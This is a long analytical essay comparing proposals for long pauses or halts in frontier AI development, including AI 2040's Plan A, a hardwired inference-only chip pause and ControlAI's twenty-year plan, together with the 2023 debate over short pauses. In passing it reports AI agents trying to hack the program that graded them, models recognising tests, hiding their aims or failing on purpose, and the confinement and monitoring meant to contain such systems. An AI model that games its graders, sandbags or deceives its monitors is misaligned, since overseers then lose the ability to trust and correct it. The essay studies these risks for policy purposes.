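Some researchers and campaigners think six months is far too short but still want to set a rough length for a stop in advance. Their plans run for ten or twenty years. They disagree about how much training AI developers could do in the meantime, and they chose the lengths in different ways.

### AI 2040: a slowdown agreed by the United States and China

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction, though one "plausible enough to aim for". The scenario assumes that the United States acts in its own and the world's best interests, while China acts as it probably would in reality. It therefore gives little indication of how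 likely the United States is to want such a deal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the plan, described its principles to Rodriguez and Cox as advice for a president in 2028 or 2029. The first is to buy time by preventing an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid form of recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the interview, describes this as prohibiting rapid, automated AI research while letting progress continue at closer to its historical pace. The second is that companies should publish their research.

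The deal begins with a short pause. Each government declares its chips and data centres, and the whole world stops training new models while people keep using existing ones. After long negotiations, several companies resume training under joint rules.

Inspectors would enforce the rules mainly by watching chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who worked on drafts of the plan, each country would put its chips in "white sites" that the other country's auditors could monitor. More auditors would sit in chip factories to make sure that new chips went to these sites. The United States could then be confident of seeing at least 98.5% of China's chips, and China would have similar assurance. But a country with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 1.5% of them, or 15,000, which would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about 13 months.

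Most of this inspection system doesn't exist yet. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet in the scenario, governments go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Plan A acknowledges that slow progress on verification would make the plan riskier and more expensive, but still favors it over an unrestricted race.

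### Why Plan A slows methods more than chips

MIRI would cap the size of training runs and restrict research. The AI Futures Project would let training runs grow and try to make that growth the main source of improvement, while regulators held back better methods. Inspectors can count chips and switch them off, but governments cannot take back a good algorithm once people know it.

Publishing all frontier research is meant to slow the development of new methods. The argument is that companies would have less reason to look for improvements that their rivals could copy at once. Each government could also see what the other's companies were trying, object to a method it thought dangerous, and perhaps agree with the other to ban it. However, a secret project could use every published improvement too, and regulators would have to spot a dangerous idea before anyone wrote it up.

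Companies would not have to publish their weights. Anyone who had the weights could remove the model's safeguards, and a covert laboratory could use the model for its own research. By default in the scenario, AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything is two months from superintelligence, so even a brief secret effort with a stolen or downloaded model could be disastrous.

Plan A would let models keep improving during the decade, partly because it expects them to help with alignment research. It also argues that any deal is unlikely to last. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after about thirty years, and Plan A says a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. If it did, countries would resume the race having learned little about controlling advanced AI, and a hidden project might have used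 the interval to get ahead. Plan A therefore favors reaching superintelligence deliberately, while the deal still holds.

So the delay has to be long enough for safety research and short enough for the deal to survive. Lifland argued in December 2026 that getting the risk very low would take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. How long a deal would survive is a guess about politics, and people who expect treaties to last longer have a good reason to prefer a longer delay.

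The proposal also includes a safeguard, called "mutually assured compute destruction", to keep the new hardware from feeding a race if the deal collapsed. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips there before they could be taken. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. This might work for the hardware built under the deal, provided that each side believed the other would act within hours. It would do much less about the chips that both countries already had at home.

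### Pacing in the United States alone

A treaty needs China's agreement, and American rules do not. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested four measures that the US government could impose on its own companies. Its staff worked them out in less than a week, after AI companies' employees published their open letter, and called them tentative. They would start with the easiest and choose only one of the middle two:

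- Companies would temporarily stop improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
- Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research.
- Companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations, and the government would set a ceiling.

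The second measure would leave about 5% of a company's compute for making AI more capable. OpenAI spent roughly half of its compute on research and development in 2025, so for a company like OpenAI this would be close to a tenfold cut. But the 5% would amount to more compute as companies bought more chips. If their total compute grew fivefold a year, as the compute used in frontier training runs has, the 5% share would equal the old research budget after about 17 months. The paper also acknowledges that a fixed share adds most of its extra time early, when models are less capable, and that extra time would be preferable later.

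The proposal is also meant to close loopholes. A company could pay a customer to generate training data, or train on records of customers' conversations, so it would have to promise to do neither. Safety research is harder to police, since an experiment that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful. Companies would have to publish the code and results of anything they counted as safety work, so a company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. The drawback is that companies might keep their best methods out of these experiments, making them less relevant to their best models. The proposal would therefore start with a 5% minimum and some approved exceptions, then raise the minimum to 25% if the rule works.

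The nine-month rule is a much longer version of Amodei's 60 to 90 days. The public would probably also get each model before the company used it to build the next one, so outsiders could find its faults first. Sceptics might accept the rule because it would burden companies little if AI cannot speed up research much.

The authors think Washington could hold its companies back for about a year. They put the American lead at four to eight months, but much of China's progress depends on distilling American models and using American algorithms. If the United States stopped, Chinese companies would lose those sources and need about a year to catch up, twice the estimate by Scher and colleagues. American companies are also poorly protected against foreign spies, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal.

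To illustrate how a risk ceiling might work, the group supposes a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over if companies proceed at full speed. American rules and independent assessors lower that chance to around 40% in this example. The group stresses how uncertain these figures are, but they help explain why it regards domestic rules as a first step. Even if the policy succeeded, a 40% chance of permanently losing control would be a terrible outcome.

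In August the authors were confident that strict limits should begin once companies reached "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI, but they disagreed about whether to impose the limits sooner. The authors' median forecasts for Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. By December Lifland was recommending a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. Negotiators would then seek either Plan A or MIRI's halt. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind.

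### The hardwired pause

More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a different ten-year plan in a working paper in early October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Unlike Plan A, this plan would stop frontier training for all ten years. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at Berkeley, explained it to Nautilus.

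Training works backwards through a model's network to calculate how each weight contributed to an error, whereas inference leaves the weights unchanged. Holliday said that an inference-only chip restricts operations that training needs and specialises in those that inference needs. Even with many of these chips, neither a person nor an AI system trying to build its successor could efficiently train a better model. Governments could also require the chips to run only models that had passed safety tests.

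The strictest kind has the model built into the hardware. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has etched the weights of Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B into a chip that can run nothing else, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. The company claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second per user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, though nobody had published independent tests. The model's eight billion parameters fill a chip of 815 square millimetres, so at that density a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips. The chip also has some rewritable memory for small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour, but someone would have to train those on other hardware.

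Few companies want a chip that can run only one model when a better model will appear within months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, argue that a pause would remove this problem because the approved models would stay in use for years. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived, leaving less hardware for a race if the pause ended. This is the main advantage over a pause that lets training chips accumulate. The English version of the article, in Mint, acknowledges a drawback, which is that the companies that already own frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

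Like MIRI's agreement, the plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and considers a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. In the worst case, governments could halt production entirely. Barnett speculates that a new manufacturing method could one day make chips without giant factories, which would make new chips much harder to track.

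During the changeover, governments would have to find the existing training chips and check that nobody was training on them. Fithian expects finding the chips to be manageable, because large purchases leave records and businesses declare expensive equipment to get tax deductions. He also argues that cheating would matter only on an enormous scale. Training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

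Checking what the chips are doing is harder, and Plan A's opening pause has the same problem. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* names three methods, at least one of which would have to work before its author would be confident that inspectors could substantially slow training:

- The chips would prove that they had spent more than 95% of their computation on known work.
- Operators would wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that nobody could build up a new set of weights.
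- Inspectors would recompute the chips' outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01% of their capacity for hidden messages, which a secret training run would need to coordinate its chips.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Fithian also expects the tools to take some time to become reliable.

The ten years come from an estimate of how long such controls could work, not how long safety research would take. Eichengreen and his co-authors say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the low end of the range that Barnett reports, the compute needed to match Grok 4 would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years (3¹⁰). Sixteen H100s could then train such a model in about six days. For the pause to last a decade, the shortage of training chips would also have to slow the discovery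 of better methods. It might, since researchers would have far less hardware for experiments, but existing models could still help them look for new ideas.

Eichengreen and his colleagues suggest allowing some experiments during the pause at internationally run "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Safety research could continue there, but the sites would need very tight security because they would hold much of the remaining equipment that could restart the race.

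### ControlAI's twenty years

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, has the longest timetable of these plans. Its first phase is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Governments would ban superintelligence, AI that can break out of its computing environment, and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. Developers of powerful systems would need licences and would have to justify their safety claims. Other AI development, including training, could continue.

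*A Narrow Path* proposes using the pause to build institutions as well as to do research. In the second phase, countries would set up an international system to enforce the rules, including a shared laboratory, so that no country had to race for fear of another. In the third phase, researchers would develop a science of intelligence that could predict and measure what a system can do before anyone builds it. People would build transformative AI only after that, and would keep it under human control.

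Twenty years is a judgement about how long all this would take, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests that it is not excessive. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after 23 years. Nuclear material did not become easier to make every year, which helped diplomats then. Better AI training methods, however, would probably wear down a limit on computing power well before twenty years had passed. Automated research could bring those methods even sooner, so the ban on AI that improves other AI is especially important to ControlAI's plan.

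## Why halt advocates rejected short and triggered pauses

Most people who want a long halt would accept a short pause if they could get nothing better, but they object to making it the goal because they expect safety research to take far longer than six months. They also object to waiting for a trigger before pausing, because they doubt that anyone would recognise the danger in time.

Much of this argument took place in 2023, in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was and whether it would help. Scott Alexander summed up the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* and sorted the proposed stops into four kinds:

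- A simple pause lasts for a fixed time, like the six months in the 2023 letter.
- A surgical pause begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts no longer than the leading developers' head start.
- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have an agency that can check frontier models.
- A total stop has no planned end.

The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander thought people had signed it to show support for one of the stronger positions. Halt advocates and most of their critics therefore agreed that stopping for six months and then carrying on as before would achieve little, but they disagreed about what to do instead.

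### How long safety research might take

In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky noted that it took more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it would not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. Researchers would also have to succeed at the first critical attempt, because if a superhuman AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the design.

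The comparison with 60 years is loose because for most of that time few people worked on AI, and their computers were far too weak for the methods that eventually succeeded. Progress on safety will depend on how many people work on it and what they can test, as well as on how much time they have. If the roughly 100 full-time safety researchers of 2023 needed thirty years, they would do 3,000 years of work between them. A field of 3,000 people couldn't finish that work in one year, because later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, but it would probably need much less than thirty.

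Scher and colleagues make a more careful case, which holds even if Yudkowsky's thirty-year figure is wrong. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. Because experts disagree so much about how hard alignment is, they want, as a precaution, an agreement that can last for decades and that leaders could shorten if the problem turned out to be easier. They also expect governments to need years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

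The main reply is that extra time helps little without better models to study. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that researchers make progress by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what fails. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She used the years before GPT-3 as evidence of what a pause would do. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose system to experiment on, so they relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. In her view they achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She noted that MIRI had admitted that its own research from that period had failed.

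A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* noted that if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, MIRI was always likely to fail, so its failure doesn't show that newer methods will succeed. Researchers who paused in 2023 would also have had GPT-4 to study, a much better subject than anything available before 2020. The few alignment researchers Alexander asked said they still had plenty of work to do on it. Belrose's objection has weakened since then, because researchers who stopped now could study much stronger models, which MIRI's agreement would let them keep using.

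Belrose also believed that alignment was easier than halt advocates supposed. Developers can read and adjust every weight in a neural network, which nobody can do with every connection in a human brain. Training uses this access to calculate how to change each weight so that the model scores better. She argued that training would almost surely weaken a model's secret plan to kill people, because the plan would not help the model score well, and training tends to favour the simplest solution that scores well.

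Yudkowsky called the same weights "giant inscrutable arrays". Developers can change every number without knowing what any of them means. Training also corrects only what the graders can see, so if a model behaves well whenever it is graded, training does little to change what it would do elsewhere. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded them, which is a way to score well without doing the task. That counts against Belrose's confidence, though it doesn't show that the problem can't be solved.

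Belrose put the existential risk from a failure of alignment at 1–2%, whereas Yudkowsky thought death was almost certain. These different estimates help explain why they disagreed about how long to wait. Nobody has shown that making AI safe will take decades, but it could take five years or more, which is enough to rule out a six-month pause as a solution.

### Asking for too little

Yudkowsky called the moratorium proposed in the 2023 letter "an improvement on the margin", but he refused to sign the letter, partly because he thought it understated the danger. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might cause human extinction, they often said that perhaps nobody should build it. He thought this was a sane reaction, and he didn't want anyone to tell those people that a six-month moratorium would fix the problem.

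This argument has some merit. A politician who hears that a technology might kill everyone, and that the remedy is a pause of a few months, could reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't believe the warning.

David Manheim answered that serious supporters of a pause never meant it to stand alone. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power, make clear that existing laws applied to AI, and commit to building international regulation. He also proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to approve small models quickly and check frontier models carefully. In the comments on Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, he accused her of attacking a straw man by assuming that the pause would end with nothing in place. She replied that calling a pause a stop-gap does not ensure that anything follows it. Events in 2023 gave her some support, since governments discussed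 AI a great deal but set no limits on training.

A regulatory pause could also be much stricter than it sounds. Alexander expected an AI regulator to behave like the San Francisco officials who approve almost no housing. He thought this would be depressing if the worst AI could do was produce more spam, but perhaps worth accepting if AI could destroy the world.

Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher) similarly worried that campaigning for a pause without specifying its length would make an indefinite pause more likely, which he thought would probably do more harm than good. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguished temporary moratoriums from those that became indefinite bans. Scientists soon resumed recombinant DNA research after the 1974 moratorium, and the 2014 moratorium on "gain of function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous, was also temporary. The ban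 on nuclear tests above ground became permanent.

Barnett's warning gives halt advocates a reason to support a short pause, which might be the easiest way to get a long one because governments can extend an existing rule more easily than they can create a new one. The modest request of 2023 also did not stop anyone from asking for more. The Future of Life Institute, which made that request, called for a prohibition on superintelligence two years later. Governments rejected both the six-month pause and the worldwide shutdown that Yudkowsky demanded the same week, so his bolder demand had no visible advantage. His complaint was a better reason to describe the danger plainly than to refuse to sign the letter.

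### The jump after a short pause

A pause that stops training but not the purchase of chips is partly undone when it ends. Suppose that the largest training runs have been growing fivefold a year, roughly the rate that Epoch AI estimates, and that developers keep adding chips at the same pace while they wait. After a pause of *m* months, the largest run they can attempt, relative to their last one, is

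5^(*m*/12)

If training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by a factor of about 2.2 in six months. After a six-month pause, developers could therefore start a run 2.2 times as large as their last one, which is about the size they would have reached by then without a pause.

The result depends heavily on what happens to the chips. The table's last column shows how far behind the old trend a developer would be when the pause ended.

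| Growth in computing capacity during a six-month pause | Largest run afterwards, compared with the last one | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, as before | 2.2 times | None |
| Half as fast (about 2.2-fold a year) | 1.5 times | 3 months |
| Only as fast as chips improve for the price | 1.15 times | About 5 months |
| None | The same size | 6 months |

The third row uses Belrose's figure that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. It represents a pause in which companies spend no more than before on chips but get better ones for their money. A six-month pause would delay AI development by nearly six months if companies also stopped expanding their data centres, which the letter did not ask them to do.

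These figures are rough. They leave out better methods, which would have raised the jump in effective compute to about 3.9 times at the rates used earlier. But companies need time to prepare a larger run, so they might not use all the extra capacity at once. In 2023 Alexander reported a common belief that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big run anyway. If so, the pause might not have delayed anything.

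Critics of pauses worried most about a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterward. When models improve gradually, developers can find and fix a problem in a fairly simple system before building a stronger one. Belrose thought nearly all the catastrophic risk came from sudden leaps, which leave no time for this. But a six-month pause would lead to a 2.2-fold jump in compute, which is small compared with the roughly seventyfold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The main problem with a pause that short is that it would change very little. The danger of a leap becomes serious only with longer pauses. At the same rate, a two-year pause would lead to a 25-fold jump.

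Halt advocates are right that a short pause is partly undone afterwards, but this favours a longer halt only if the halt also covers chips and research. Belrose calculated that better chips alone would make AI at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty, and that they would also make existing models more capable by letting them try many answers and check them. MIRI's agreement avoids much of this by putting chips under inspection and restricting research. The problem is better addressed by limiting more things, as well as or instead of stopping for longer.

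### Stopping alone

A pause by one country gains time only until a competitor elsewhere catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need six months to do so, and the AI Futures Project expects a year. On either estimate, the United States could not gain the decades that halt advocates want by stopping alone.

Belrose also thought companies in the pausing country might secretly train models on hardware abroad, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs elsewhere. Rules with too many loopholes could have a similar effect within one country. *We're Not Ready*, a post about pauses and responsible scaling policies, warns that such rules could amount to an "honor system", in which the people most worried about the risks leave AI development and the rest race ahead.

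Supporters of a surgical pause see the same lead as an opportunity for safety work. Alexander joked that if the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the right length for a pause would be 1.9999 years, which would let the leading developers use nearly all of their head start and still finish first. With a six-month lead, the pause could last almost six months. A single company could in theory pause without any agreement, but for even less time, because its American rivals are close behind.

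The two sides disagree about how much the lead matters. A surgical pause makes sense if the leading developer is more careful than its rivals, since the world is then safer if it finishes first. MIRI thinks superintelligence would threaten everyone whoever built it, so being first would not protect anyone. But on that view, a country that pauses alone loses nothing by letting a rival catch up, and it gains some months in which other governments might join in. MIRI's estimate therefore shows that a national pause is not enough, but such a pause could still be useful even to someone who shares MIRI's fears.

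A pause might also end at a bad moment. Zach Stein-Perlman, who contributed to the forum debate, warned in an email to Alexander that the United States might notice China catching up and cancel the pause early. American companies would then train on all the hardware they had accumulated, with China close behind and little time for caution. A government that plans to use its lead to work on safety would need to decide in advance what to do when the lead is gone.

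### Whether a trigger would fire in time

A capability-triggered pause avoids several of these objections, since it need not end after six months. But it works only if someone notices the danger. Yudkowsky thought a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without realising, because such thresholds may not be obvious and nobody can calculate in advance when a model will reach them.

Scher and colleagues answer the question "Why not wait and pause later?" with four reasons:

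- Nobody has a reliable way to predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so they would rather set a limit too low than discover that it was too high.
- A stop has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Afterwards governments would also have to control its use, which would require much more intrusive inspection.
- If AI became able to do much of the work of AI research, it could find more efficient methods that made up for limits on hardware.
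- Chips will keep spreading, and governments may start building large secret data centres once they understand what is at stake.

The second reason is the strongest. Testing for an ability normally requires a finished or partly trained model, so by the time the trigger fires, the dangerous model exists and somebody may already have copied it. Developers can reduce the problem by testing models during training or by predicting their abilities from smaller runs, as OpenAI did in August 2026 before it restarted its largest run. But predictions are least reliable when a new method brings a sudden improvement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, which a trigger based on the usual trend would have missed.

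Measurement has also become harder. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A pause rule triggered at 16 hours could still work, but one triggered at a month of work would need harder tasks, and the people writing them would have to stay ahead of quickly improving models.

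Bengio and colleagues warned that models are increasingly able to recognise tests, which could make a dangerous system look safe. This matters most for tests of alignment, because a badly aligned model can hide its aims just by behaving well when it thinks someone is watching. To hide an ability, it would have to fail a task on purpose, and developers may catch this by training it hard on the task or offering it other ways to succeed. A trigger based on what a model can do is therefore more reliable than one based on whether it seems trustworthy. But the safeguards that let a company resume often depend on judgements of trustworthiness, so test recognition may undermine decisions to end a pause more than decisions to start one.

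Expert opinion cannot dependably replace tests as the trigger for a pause. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post by a pause advocate, AI researchers sounded optimistic about alignment until shortly before the Hugging Face attack became public, and the mood changed afterwards. A pause triggered by their general impression would have come only after the attack.

The usual reply to MIRI's objection is to leave a wide margin. Alexander reported that supporters of a surgical pause recommended being very conservative about both when to stop and how long a lead to assume. A regulator could set the trigger at an ability well short of the dangerous one, so that even a careless measurement would trigger the pause in time. This meets much of the objection, but it makes the trigger less attractive to the people it was meant to win over. A wider margin will stop more models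 that turn out to be harmless, which increases the pressure to ignore or rewrite the rule. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause even though that promise had no such margin. At the extreme, a trigger low enough to be safe under great uncertainty would already have been met, resulting in the halt that MIRI wants.

Even a good trigger might not satisfy people who mainly fear deception. Alexander explained that a total stop appeals to people who expect AI to trick regulators into thinking it is safe, or who think a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous even on a regulator's own computer. A better test doesn't help with the second concern, because running the test would itself be dangerous. Current evidence supports the weaker conclusion that tests can already show that some abilities are close enough to justify stopping, but cannot show that a model which passes is safe.

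### The case for a late pause

A society that can pause only once should probably not do so at the first opportunity. Supporters of a surgical pause share Amodei's view that researchers learn more from very capable models than from weak ones, and very capable models may also be able to do some of the research themselves. Alexander was willing to consider either a surgical or a regulatory pause, with a strong version if many countries joined and a weaker one otherwise.

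The philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He favours being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before using it widely. He compares humanity to a patient who will die without a dangerous operation. The patient should wait if a safer method is coming, but not so long that they die of the disease first.

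Bostrom starts with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching increases average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The arithmetic is right, but the striking figure comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

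He then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe faster than people die of other causes. In the simplest version of this model, the best moment to launch comes roughly when

risk × yearly rate at which the risk falls = (1 − risk) × yearly death rate

A person with 40 years left to live has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If research cut the risk from AI by a tenth each year, the benefit of waiting another year would equal the harm once the risk had fallen to about 19%. A risk that began at 50% would take about nine years to fall that far. Bostrom also finds that the best delay is usually shorter than ten years. In this example, people who follow this reasoning would wait much longer than six months, then accept nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

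Most people would hesitate to accept that, partly because Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves out the future generations that would be lost if everyone died. He leaves that wider perspective for later work, but cites his own earlier result that very long delays can be best for those who count future people, if the delays reduce the risk of extinction. Even in the current model, the best choice is never to launch if, as halt advocates believe, the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it.

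Bostrom's recommendation of a short, late pause depends on a further assumption. He supposes that safety research speeds up sharply once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can examine and test the real thing. He divides the period after that into four stages:

- Research is very fast for a few weeks or months.
- It remains fast for about a year.
- It returns to its earlier pace for several years.
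- After that, it becomes very slow.

The best pause in his examples usually lasts months or a few years, since most of the benefit comes early. In many cases it would even be best to reach human-level AI sooner than expected, so that the fast research could begin. But he assumes this burst of progress without measuring it. If researchers learned no faster from the finished system, there would be less reason to pause at that point, and the only reason to hurry towards it would be to save lives sooner.

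Bostrom also adds imperfect safety tests to the model. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes such a test four times out of five, and one with a 10% chance passes nine times out of ten. These tests can identify a terrible system, but they are poor at separating a fairly dangerous system from one half as dangerous. They still help in his model, because people can launch early after a run of passes and wait after a run of failures. He stresses that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

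The largest gap in Bostrom's model is its assumption that the AI can cause the catastrophe only when people launch it, which makes a pause after the system exists a safe time for study. MIRI believes that the danger begins with the training run. The Hugging Face attack supports MIRI's view, since the model that carried it out was unreleased. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but a pause would be much less useful if the system could do serious harm while researchers were studying it.

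Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's paper as showing that a pause might make sense at the very end but would be risky (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read it as mostly an argument for rushing and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Each description fits part of the paper, since Bostrom recommends speed before human-level AI and a short wait afterwards.

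A late pause need not be short. In Plan A, as Alexander describes it in his later Astral Codex Ten post, the United States and China would stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the greatest human experts, then spend roughly ten years using it to work on alignment and other problems. They would not have to trust these systems completely, because the plan relies mainly on keeping them confined:

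- The data centres' connections would be so slow that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades.
- Guards would search people entering and leaving for storage devices.
- AI systems from other companies and countries would watch what each system did and report anything suspicious to people.
- Researchers would deliberately create some misaligned systems in secure conditions to see how they behaved.

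Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a true superintelligence. But it might contain systems at the level of the best humans, and billions of them could do more research in a decade than people could in many centuries.

MIRI's Yudkowsky had already written in 2023 that OpenAI's intention to have a future AI do "our AI alignment homework" ought to make any sensible person panic. Scher and colleagues are milder and think such a plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. They doubt the first human-level systems could solve a hard problem quickly, and they fear stronger ones, which might solve it, would be more dangerous to use. They add that people would need good reason to believe the systems were aligned or under control, and they think neither is likely.

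Plan A's ten years would give weaker systems much longer to work, so people would have less need to build stronger ones. But they still might not be able to trust the results, because a deceptive system could propose an alignment method with a hidden flaw. People would have to check its work, and some of it might be too difficult for them to follow.

A triggered pause could also come too late. Plan A assumes that, by default, superintelligence would follow within two months of a model reaching the threshold. If so, inspectors who needed three months to confirm that a model had reached it would be too slow. Plan A deals with this by placing nearly all chips under inspection years before the long pause begins. A country that hoped to stop late would therefore have to start building much of MIRI's inspection system now.

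## What would end each kind of stop

Someone eventually has to decide whether to end a stop, however it began. A usable exit condition specifies what evidence would justify resuming, who would weigh it, and what happens to the restrictions if those people disagree. People proposing stops have mostly focused on the evidence.

The table compares the main proposals. Quotation marks enclose the proposers' own words.

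| Stop | What must be true | Who judges | Time limit | If the judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause of 2023 | Shared protocols make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Laboratories and outside auditors | At least six months, no maximum | Not specified |
| MIRI's agreement | AI development is no longer "catastrophically dangerous" | The United States and China | None | The limits stay |
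| PauseAI's treaty | People can build the systems safely and under democratic control | An international agency and its member states | None | Not specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence | "Broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" | Nobody named | None | Not specified |
| Pauses by Anthropic and OpenAI | The company thinks its safeguards are good enough | The company | Usually weeks | The company's leaders decide |
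| Law proposed by Anthropic's head | Safety has improved to match the model's abilities | A government agency | 60–90 days for the waiting period, none for the thresholds | The agency decides |
| OpenAI's movable limits | The developer has proved its safeguards for the next level | Not specified | None | Not specified |
| Plan A | Safety research is ready for superintelligence | The American and Chinese governments | About ten years | The joint rules stay unless one side breaks them |
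| Hardwired pause | No safety test | Participating governments | A decade or more | Not specified |
| Pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal department has its staff and rules | The US government | None | Not specified |
| Ban in the Sanders–Casar bill | No test | Congress, by passing a new law | None | The ban stays |
| Stop AI's ban | No test | Nobody | None | The ban stays |

### What people would have to prove

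The 2023 letter set the strictest test, that AI systems be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If regulators applied that standard as strictly as juries are meant to, a few well-informed sceptics could keep training stopped for years. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a broad consensus, which allows some dissent, but it does not specify how much. Experts are far from agreeing today. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If that share fell to 10%, many people would say there was a consensus, though one expert in ten would still see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

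Public buy-in needs a separate measure, such as a referendum or a vote in parliament, because voters might reject a system that experts trusted, for instance if it would take their jobs. The signatories want both conditions met.

MIRI's authors are more specific about the evidence. They write that the conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include":

- a field of alignment research with "a years-long track record" of solving its problems
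- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a global AI project, under international monitoring, that "proceeds with due caution"

World leaders might add conditions of their own, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power.

These four conditions are only suggestions. They do not appear in the agreement's articles on revision and duration, so the council could lift the limits on other grounds, or keep them after all four were met. Requiring a years-long record does set a practical minimum, since no field could meet it in the first year. It is harder to say what the record would prove, because methods that had worked on existing models for ten years might still fail on a much more capable one, which is the case people are worried about.

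Alignment research cannot meet PauseAI's condition of democratic control, so the stop PauseAI proposes would last until countries had also settled who would control the technology.

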